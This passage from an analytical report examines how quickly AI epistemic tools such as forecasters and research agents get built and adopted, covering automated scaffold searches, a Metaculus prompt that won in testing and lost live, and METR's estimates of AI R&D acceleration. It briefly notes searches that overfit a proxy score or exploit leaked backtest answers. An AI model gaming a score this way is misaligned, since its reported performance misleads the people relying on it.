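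*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to write the scaffolds. A typical run tested about 60 of them over 20 rounds and took a few hours. The table compares the scaffold the search found with the best alternative in each test.

| Task | Best alternative | Found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting text into categories, three datasets | 40.9% | 48.6% |
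| Sorting text, nine datasets not used in the search | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Olympiad-level maths with a library of solved problems, average of five models | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| TerminalBench-2 (command-line tasks), Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 76.4% |
| TerminalBench-2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% |

The search clearly worked, but the gains over good existing methods were mostly small. Two-thirds of the improvement in the first row came from one dataset, on which a model predicts criminal charges from descriptions of cases. On a chemistry dataset the new scaffold did slightly worse than the best older one. In maths, the improvement was 4.7 points over a model without the library but only 0.7 points over an ordinary way of searching it. (Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the 81.8% on TerminalBench-2 from the public code.)

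The TerminalBench-2 results also come from the same 89 tasks used in the search, and a search over many candidates selects partly for luck. If 60 scaffolds were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would typically be four to five points too high. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites research that found limited gains on new tasks and warned about this kind of overlap. In 115 of 162 runs by Ursekar and colleagues, the chosen scaffold scored lower in the final test than the best score during practice, although harder test questions could also explain that.

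### When does a search help most?

Ursekar and colleagues gave five leading models the job of improving scaffolds for four kinds of task. They measured how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

gain = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A scaffold that goes from 34% to 78% has a gain of 0.44 / 0.66, or about 0.67. The gain depended heavily on the starting point. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the average gain was 0.31 starting from a program that did nothing, 0.16 from a general agent that scored 47.5%, and 0.02 from a research agent that scored 59.6%. The pattern was almost the same on the command-line tasks.

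Forecasting companies already have good scaffolds, so a search may not improve them much. It would help more with a job that nobody has written software for.

The scaffolds only partly carried over to other models. On three of the four tasks, every scaffold lost some of its gain with two models that the search had not used. Lee and colleagues' maths scaffold carried over better, improving all five models' results by 1.6 to 8.7 points compared with no library. But a partial loss matters less if a search takes only a few hours, because the builder can repeat the search for each new model.

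Some of the agents' techniques are familiar from forecasting. In one run, Claude Opus 5 was improving a scaffold that answers questions about company documents. It had the scaffold make three attempts in parallel and merge the answers, then increased the number of attempts to six.

Researchers disagree about what information a search needs. When Lee and colleagues let the coding agent read detailed logs as well as scores, the median scaffold's accuracy on the practice tasks rose from 34.6% to 50.0%. In Ursekar and colleagues' study, agents asked for full logs in only 7 of 180 runs, and those that spent more of their effort reading results tended to gain less. Lee and colleagues' evidence is stronger, since they changed only what the agent could see, but it covers a single kind of task. *HarnessFlow* (November 2026) instead changes how the search is organised. It arranges all the versions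 in a tree, so the agent can return to an earlier one and branch off from it.

These searches can't have shortened the lags of earlier years. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. Models are still getting better at it. Ursekar and colleagues followed two model families, Claude and GPT, and in both the July 2026 version improved scaffolds more than the November 2025 version.

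### A prompt that won in development and lost live

The test closest to building an epistemic tool is a search for better forecasting prompts at Metaculus. In June 2025, Wilson, an engineer there, had software generate prompts and test them on 112 questions, then compared the best two with the original prompt on 230 others. The highest possible score was 38.8, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.

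| Model | Original prompt | Better of two optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

The prompts written for GPT-4.1 also improved two other OpenAI models but made DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 worse. Wilson tentatively concluded that an optimised prompt works only for models from the same company.

Metaculus then entered GPT-4.1 in the fall 2025 tournament with both prompts. Metaculus reports that, over about 350 questions, the optimised prompt averaged 2.76 points and the original averaged 4.71.

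The most likely reason is that the search used the wrong measure of success. To avoid waiting for events, Wilson scored each forecast as if the human crowd's probability were the true one. If the crowd says 70%, a bot that also says 70% gets about 12 points, and one that says 90% gets about −10, even if it has found important news that the crowd missed. The optimised prompt may therefore have made GPT-4.1 better at matching the crowd rather than better at forecasting.

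Metaculus lists other possible causes, none of which it has tested. Some of the crowd's forecasts may have been out of date. The practice questions may also have been unrepresentative, because they were all yes-or-no, while the tournament also includes numeric and multiple-choice questions. And the live bots average five forecasts, so a prompt that improves a single forecast may improve the average only slightly.

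Chance could also explain much of the two-point difference. In the spring 2026 tournament, the 95% confidence interval for the bot with the optimised prompt extended 3.7 points either side of its average. According to Metaculus, the bot did well that season, scoring 6.84 and coming 7th of 65 Metaculus bots, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5.2 at its standard setting. No bot that ran GPT-4.1 with the original prompt reached the top twelve. After two live seasons, it is still unclear whether the optimised prompt is better than the original.

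Other attempts in forecasting have been discouraging too. In Kacholia's 2025 thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, nine models analysed their own forecasting results and revised their prompts, but this did not make them more accurate. In Metaculus's spring survey, some bot makers had let a model experiment on its own against a scoring system, but this was almost unrelated to their tournament scores (a correlation of 0.04 across 40 bots). One maker who spent a lot of time optimising prompts on past questions told Metaculus that it helped to some extent, but that the time would have been better spent on improving the bot's research. Many of the bot's mistakes came from not having the latest figure.

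Good feedback on forecasts is also expensive. At FutureSearch's $2,000 per full backtest, testing 60 scaffolds would cost $120,000. If the backtest leaks answers, the search may just find the scaffold that best exploits the leak.

In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) reduced the wait by using 125 news websites to generate questions about the next day. Once the outcomes are known, their system, EvoForesight, trains its model on them. It also turns past forecasts into written advice for later ones and creates harder questions that target its own weaknesses. It ranked first for three weeks in a row on FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark.

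This is the best evidence so far that a forecaster can improve itself on live questions. But the system's lead over the strongest rival scaffold with the same model ranged from 0.5 to 10.7 rating points, and the comparison does not separate the effect of self-improvement from that of its original human design.

### Can a general agent do without the specialised tool?

If a general agent can do the job from a simple request, nobody has to build a tool, and the build lag disappears. This has largely happened for research reports. In the DRBench Pro comparison, Claude Opus 5 with ordinary web search ranked above specialised agents.

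Chen and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for forecasts, because they tested EvoForesight, a specialised agent, against rivals that included OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose agent. Averaged over four models, OpenClaw picked the right answer 72.3% of the time and EvoForesight 72.2%. OpenClaw's probabilities were less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.354 against 0.335, and so were its forecasts of numbers. A user who only wants to know the most likely outcome would do about as well with either agent, but someone who has to decide whether a 15% risk justifies spending money would be better off with EvoForesight.

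But the choice of general agent can matter a great deal. Ursekar and colleagues ran five ready-made agents, unmodified, on research questions that draw on a fixed collection of documents. With the same model, the agents scored between 43% and 70%. A simple scaffold written for the task scored 46%. Automated search beat them all, with a best result of about 76%. On GAIA, where the search started from a program that did nothing, its best result was 45%, below the 51% scored by the best ready-made agent.

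Bot makers have also had mixed results. One gave Anthropic's general agent software every tool they could code and reported that it worked quite well with little scaffolding. Another replaced a custom system with the same software and did worse, which they thought was probably because their prompts were much worse.

None of these tests compared a general agent, given only a one-line request, with a forecasting service that people can buy. No study seems to have followed ordinary users who asked a coding agent for a complete forecasting or research application. The GAIA result suggests that an agent can write a working assistant almost from nothing, but that agent had a program that scored each version. A charity that asks for an application usually has no such program.

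### What becomes scarce when building is cheap?

Forethought predicts that as AI takes over research and development, progress in epistemic tools will depend less on developers' effort and will be limited mainly by computing power, users' trust and ground truth. Anyone willing to spend enough on computation could then build strong tools quickly.

There is already good evidence that ground truth is in short supply. A scaffold search can't work without a score, and Metaculus's search may have gone wrong because it used a substitute score, even though the true answers to forecasting questions eventually become known.

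So far there is less evidence that computing power is the constraint. Lee and colleagues' searches took only hours. Ursekar and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same agent on the same task and detected no advantage in runs where the agent wrote more tokens. But both studies improved the software around a fixed model. Forethought's argument also covers running many experiments and training specialised models, which need far more computing power.

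Forethought worries that an early but mediocre tool could become hard to replace, because people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use. Companies also have an incentive to make their tools recommend themselves over rivals. Cheap development could make this worse in some fields. Building a good tool for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of. If it came to depend mainly on computing power, a propaganda office could build one just as easily. Nobody has yet shown this happening.

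### What happens to the two lags?

Not counting the months when no model was good enough, the citation checker from the start of this report had a build lag of 3 months and an uptake lag of 10. A coding agent that built it in a day would cut the total from 13 months to about 10, because faster building shortens only the build lag.

Agents can also shorten the uptake lag somewhat. If staff find a form confusing, they can ask for a different one and have it the same afternoon. Agents can also put forecasts where people already work. Metaculus suggests forecasting bots for office chat and add-ins for spreadsheets. It notes that companies' internal prediction markets have failed because of technology costs, the difficulty of writing questions, social disruption and maintenance time. AI makes the technology much cheaper, and question writing and maintenance much easier. It may do less about the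 social disruption, because a manager may still not want colleagues to see a forecast that gives their project a 20% chance of finishing on time.

Checking these tools is the harder problem. Metaculus describes a leading open-source bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a units error. Its maker found the error because a tournament scored the forecast. A charity with a home-made forecaster could have the same fault for years without noticing.

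Organizations that build their own tools also lose the chance to split the cost of testing a shared one. Suppose it costs $10,000 to have experts check a tool's answers on a few hundred real cases. If 100 charities use the same product, the check costs $100 each. If each charity asks an agent for its own version, they either spend $1 million between them or go without the check. They could share the test cases only if their tools did the same job, and a main attraction of building your own tool is that it can do a different one.

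An agent could remove most of the application lag for a tool that one office uses for low-stakes work, since the people who asked for it can start using it the same day and will notice if it is useless. A hospital or a court would still need evidence that the tool works and someone to take responsibility for it. If agents produce many slightly different, untested tools, such institutions may take longer to adopt any of them.

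## Is the lag long enough for deliberate effort to matter?

A charity or a government could pay people to shorten the lag instead of leaving the work to companies and their agents. In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argued that far more people should do this work. Their main concern is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of a disaster from which humanity never recovers. They consider rapid AI progress the greatest source of this risk, and think that better forecasts, fact-checking and negotiation could help people avoid the worst outcomes. The same reasoning applies to smaller dangers such as floods, since a forecast is more useful before the damage happens.

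### The argument for speeding tools up

The argument has four premises:

1. Some useful tools come into use later than the models would allow.
2. Deliberate effort can shorten the delay.
3. Markets would not soon do the same work anyway.
4. The time gained can fall when the tool matters.

All four conditions have to be true of the same tool. A forecasting tool for traders might come late but attract plenty of investment without a donor's help. A tool for parish councils might attract no investment, but perhaps no important decision depends on having it a year sooner.

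Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, find it hard to imagine deliberate effort bringing an important application forward by decades, because companies usually build valuable tools fairly soon after models make them possible. They think the possible gain may be only a few weeks or months for the most profitable or fashionable applications, but many months or even years for those that are less profitable, harder to imagine or held up by some other obstacle.

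These figures are judgements, offered without data. The lags in forecasting and deliberation differ in a similar way. People probably waited three to six months for a public forecaster about as accurate as the best humans, but have waited more than three and a half years for a version of the Habermas Machine that a town could run itself. However, we can't tell from a long wait how far money could have shortened it.

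Forethought recommends preparing data, scaffolds and users for these tools, and persuading AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for them. Reserving computing power would matter more as AI does more of the research. Forethought also points out that one group can speed up a useful tool without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require agreement from everyone who could build it.

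Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people who work on existential risk should make this a focus. That number doesn't follow from the four premises alone, because it also depends on what those people would achieve in their present jobs, which is much harder to estimate than a lag.

### How much time can effort gain?

The gain from an effort is

gain = arrival date without the effort − arrival date with it

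where a tool arrives when it comes into routine use. In a hypothetical example, a government agency reviews AI companies' evidence that their new models are safe, and a charity pays for a tool that finds gaps in this evidence.

| | Without the charity | With the charity |
|---|---|---|
| A model first suffices | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Usable tool | January 2029 | May 2028 |
| Routine use | September 2029 | November 2028 |

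The charity gains ten months. It could not have gained more than 20, because the agency can't rely on the tool before a model can support it. In general, an effort that doesn't improve the model can't gain more time than the lag that would occur without it. To gain all 20 months, the charity would have to finish the software and train the agency's staff in advance, then switch to the new model on its release day. The gain could be larger if the effort also improved the model, for example by supplying training data that made a suitable model available in October 2027.

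The window for deliberate effort runs from the day a model is first capable enough for the tool to the day the tool would come into routine use anyway, which here is January 2028 to September 2029. People can prepare before the window opens, but after it closes the agency would have the tool even without their effort.

The value of having the tool ten months earlier depends on when the agency has to make its decision. If it has to rule on a dangerous model in March 2029, its staff will have used the tool for four months with the charity's help. Without that help, they would have to wait another six months for the tool. If the ruling is due in April 2028, the tool comes too late either way. If it is due in December 2029, the staff will have the tool either way, so the charity's money makes little difference to that decision.

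### Reasons to start early

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues for early work partly because trust depends on a track record, which takes time to build. By 2029, a forecaster that started in 2027 can show two years of scored forecasts, while an equally good one that is just starting has only backtests, which may be contaminated by leaked answers.

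Finnveden also thinks people may accept a method more readily before they know its conclusions. Two parties that disagree about a tax might both agree to an AI assessment of its effects, since each expects to be right. Once the assessment is out, the party it contradicts has a reason to attack the method. Poor methods can also persist because people who are bad at judging evidence may not recognise better ones.

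Some preparations also have deadlines. A developer could get many models with strict historical cut-offs, for testing long-range forecasts, by training a single model on its data in date order and saving copies along the way. But the developer must choose that order before an expensive training run begins, and will want to run smaller trials first to check that it doesn't make the model worse.

Finnveden says his case for lasting effects is less solid than his case that the subject is important. His point about track records is the most convincing, because more computing power can't make next year's events happen sooner. His point about parties agreeing in advance is plausible, but he gives no example of it working.

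Andreas Stuhlmüller, the chief executive of Elicit, worries that there may be very little time to use these tools. In his October 2025 talk, he described a period in which AI does much of AI research, so the risks and opportunities grow quickly. He guessed that this period would last "maybe 6-12 months?" before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

If a suitable model appeared on the first day of that period, a 20-month lag would bring the agency's tool into use 8 to 14 months after the period ended. With the charity's ten-month lag, the tool would arrive in time for a 12-month period but not for a six-month one. Shortening the lag by ten months may therefore not be enough unless people also start before the period does. Nobody has observed such a period, and Stuhlmüller put a question mark after his own figure. He told his audience that helping with adoption might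 be the most important thing they could do, and also invited them to ask whether all this would happen automatically.

### Would the market do it anyway?

Businesses and politicians already have reasons to want better predictions, so companies may build the tools without a donor. If the agency would have been using a similar tool from a start-up by December 2028 anyway, the charity's gain falls from ten months to one.

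Forethought replies that markets need time to respond, perhaps a year or two, and that donors can fund tools that companies have little commercial incentive to build. The second point is a good reason not to fund another general forecaster, since FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already compete to sell forecasts, and a better reason to fund tools for public deliberation, which have few buyers.

But the lack of buyers that keeps companies away also makes a tool hard to spread. A donor can pay programmers to finish a deliberation tool in six months, then find that no council wants to run it. Polis has been available for more than a decade and is still mostly in trials. The longest lags may therefore be among the hardest to shorten, unless donors also pay for staff and training and give officials a reason to act on the results.

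Funded work can also displace other work. If a charity announces a free tool, a start-up that planned to launch the same thing a month later may give up, and users will have gained little. Forethought accepts that the market may return to where it would have been unless the donor keeps paying. It also says that a successful early tool can encourage companies to build more by showing them that there is demand. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for epistemic tools. A donor can at least ask the likely builders about their plans before spending anything.

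A related objection is that agents will soon repeat the work for almost nothing. If the agency's tool costs $500,000 to build in 2028 and $5,000 a year later, the charity pays an extra $495,000 for its ten months, or nearly $50,000 a month. That makes sense only if the tool's monthly value to the public is higher. Forethought agrees that people should sometimes wait for cheap automation. In the meantime, it recommends work that AI will speed up least, such as work that needs people's judgements or experiments on living things.

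Agents could also shrink the gain from the charity's help. If they cut the agency's build lag to one month with or without the charity, routine use begins in August 2028 with that help and in October 2028 without it. The gain is then two months, all from faster uptake.

### Will the work outlast the next model?

Finnveden expects that much of the work that improves AI forecasts and analysis in the short run won't matter after a couple of years. Models may gain the same ability from more computing power, or AI companies may do the work better because they have more money. He therefore advises against projects that AI companies have huge incentives to pursue, such as making agents generally better at long tasks.

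In August 2024, he did recommend having AI write and resolve many forecasting questions, though he worried that models might not be good enough yet. Within about a year, Chandak, Goel and colleagues had used models to generate hundreds of thousands of questions, and other teams had done similar work. That supports his judgement of what would be useful, but researchers might also have done this work without any campaign, in which case promoting it helped little.

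Forethought's example of the danger is automated translation, where deep learning made earlier generations of tools obsolete. It advises aiming for gains in the near future, which are easier to plan because the technology will change less before they arrive. A head start can also last longer if it compounds. For example, the agency could record every gap its staff confirm in 2028 and use those records to improve the 2029 version, whatever model that version runs on.

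### Could an early tool do harm?

Forethought uses the term "trust lock-in" for lasting trust that a tool doesn't deserve. A mediocre early tool that becomes hard to replace is one example. A government or company could also cause trust lock-in deliberately, by offering a tool as a neutral adviser and shaping its answers to suit an agenda.

Forethought replies that some tool will come first in any case. If people who worry about undeserved trust hold back, someone who worries less may build it instead. This is a good answer when the alternative is another builder's tool, but a weaker one when the alternative is a better tool a little later. Suppose the charity's tool is worth $1 million a month, and the tool that would otherwise arrive in September 2029 is worth $2 million a month. Ten months of early use are worth $10 million. If the agency then keeps the charity's tool for a year after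 the better one is ready, it loses $12 million, which is more than it gained by starting early.

A donor can reduce this risk by publishing the tool's test results and letting outsiders inspect how it works. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could evaluate other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own. There is little evidence on how long institutions keep using an inferior epistemic tool, so the size of the risk is unknown.

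Some applications could also do harm by speeding up AI in general, leaving less time to make it safe. Forethought thinks this matters little for tools such as automated negotiation. Such tools might speed up AI by attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Research tools are more of a concern, because a method that helps a model review medical trials may also help it review machine learning papers. Someone whose greatest fear is faster AI progress therefore has more reason to fund deliberation tools than research agents.

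### Why a month now covers more progress

A lag of the same number of months can leave a tool further behind when models improve faster. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 29 points a year since, according to a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026). At those rates, a tool ten months behind the newest model would have been 12.5 points behind before October 2025 and would be about 24 points behind now.

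The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Across models from all developers, METR found that progress was 1.4 times as fast as before, so ten months would bring as much progress as 14 months used to. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

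Builders outside the AI companies may see less of the acceleration, because they can only use released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models rule that out. If companies' internal models pull further ahead of public ones, a town's tools could fall further behind what AI can do, even if their builders switch to every new public model immediately.

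The pace could also keep rising. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers:

1. Models improve through more training computation and through better methods. If growth in computation hasn't sped up, methods must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
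2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress in methods rises with the square root of the work. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the work.
3. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But Cotra's figure depends heavily on the second step, and AI would not have to speed researchers up as much if their work mattered more than experiments. If better models speed up research further and so lead to even better models, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, the period Stuhlmüller worries about may be close, but a council would still need as many months as before to approve and learn a new tool.

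### Does judgement improve as quickly?

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals, but many epistemic tools need judgement, which is harder to train because it lacks a ground truth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an analysis of an earlier speed-up that began around 2024, warns that AI may have improved more slowly on tasks whose answers are hard to verify than on the benchmarks.

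Tests from 2026 show that such tasks are still a weakness. In June, METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 succeed at some software tasks that no public model had solved in its tests, but on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

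Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results that included more open-ended work. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

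These results show that models' judgement is worse than people's, but it could still be improving quickly. To measure the pace, METR would have to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models. Until someone does, a doubling in the index is weak evidence about tools for policy advice or philosophy, and somewhat better evidence about forecasting, where developers can train on outcomes.

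If judgement does improve more slowly, officials will face faster technical change with advice that improves at the old pace, so better advice would be worth more. But a donor can't get a model with good judgement sooner by building software around one that lacks it. For these tools, donors would probably do more good by paying for expert judgements and evaluations, which might help developers train a better model.

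### What would show that there is no window?

The clearest sign that the lag is too short would be tools coming into routine use as soon as models can support them, without anyone making a special effort. Researchers could test this by listing tools that no current model can support, running the same scaffold on each new model to find the first that suffices, and recording when the intended users come to rely on each tool. If the gap between those two points were only a few weeks, even for tools with little commercial value, there would be too little time for deliberate effort to matter.

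A long lag alone would not show that effort helps, because money might not be able to shorten it. A funder could test this by choosing 40 neglected tools and picking 20 of them at random to support. If the supported tools arrived no earlier on average than the others, the effort would not have shortened the lag, however long it was.

Such an experiment could detect only large gains. If arrival dates typically vary by about 12 months from tool to tool, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of nearly four months. The experiment would probably detect a gain of ten months but would miss one of a few weeks. It would also take two years or more if the lags are as long as the agency's. A funder who takes Stuhlmüller's 6 to 12 months seriously would have to decide before the results came in.
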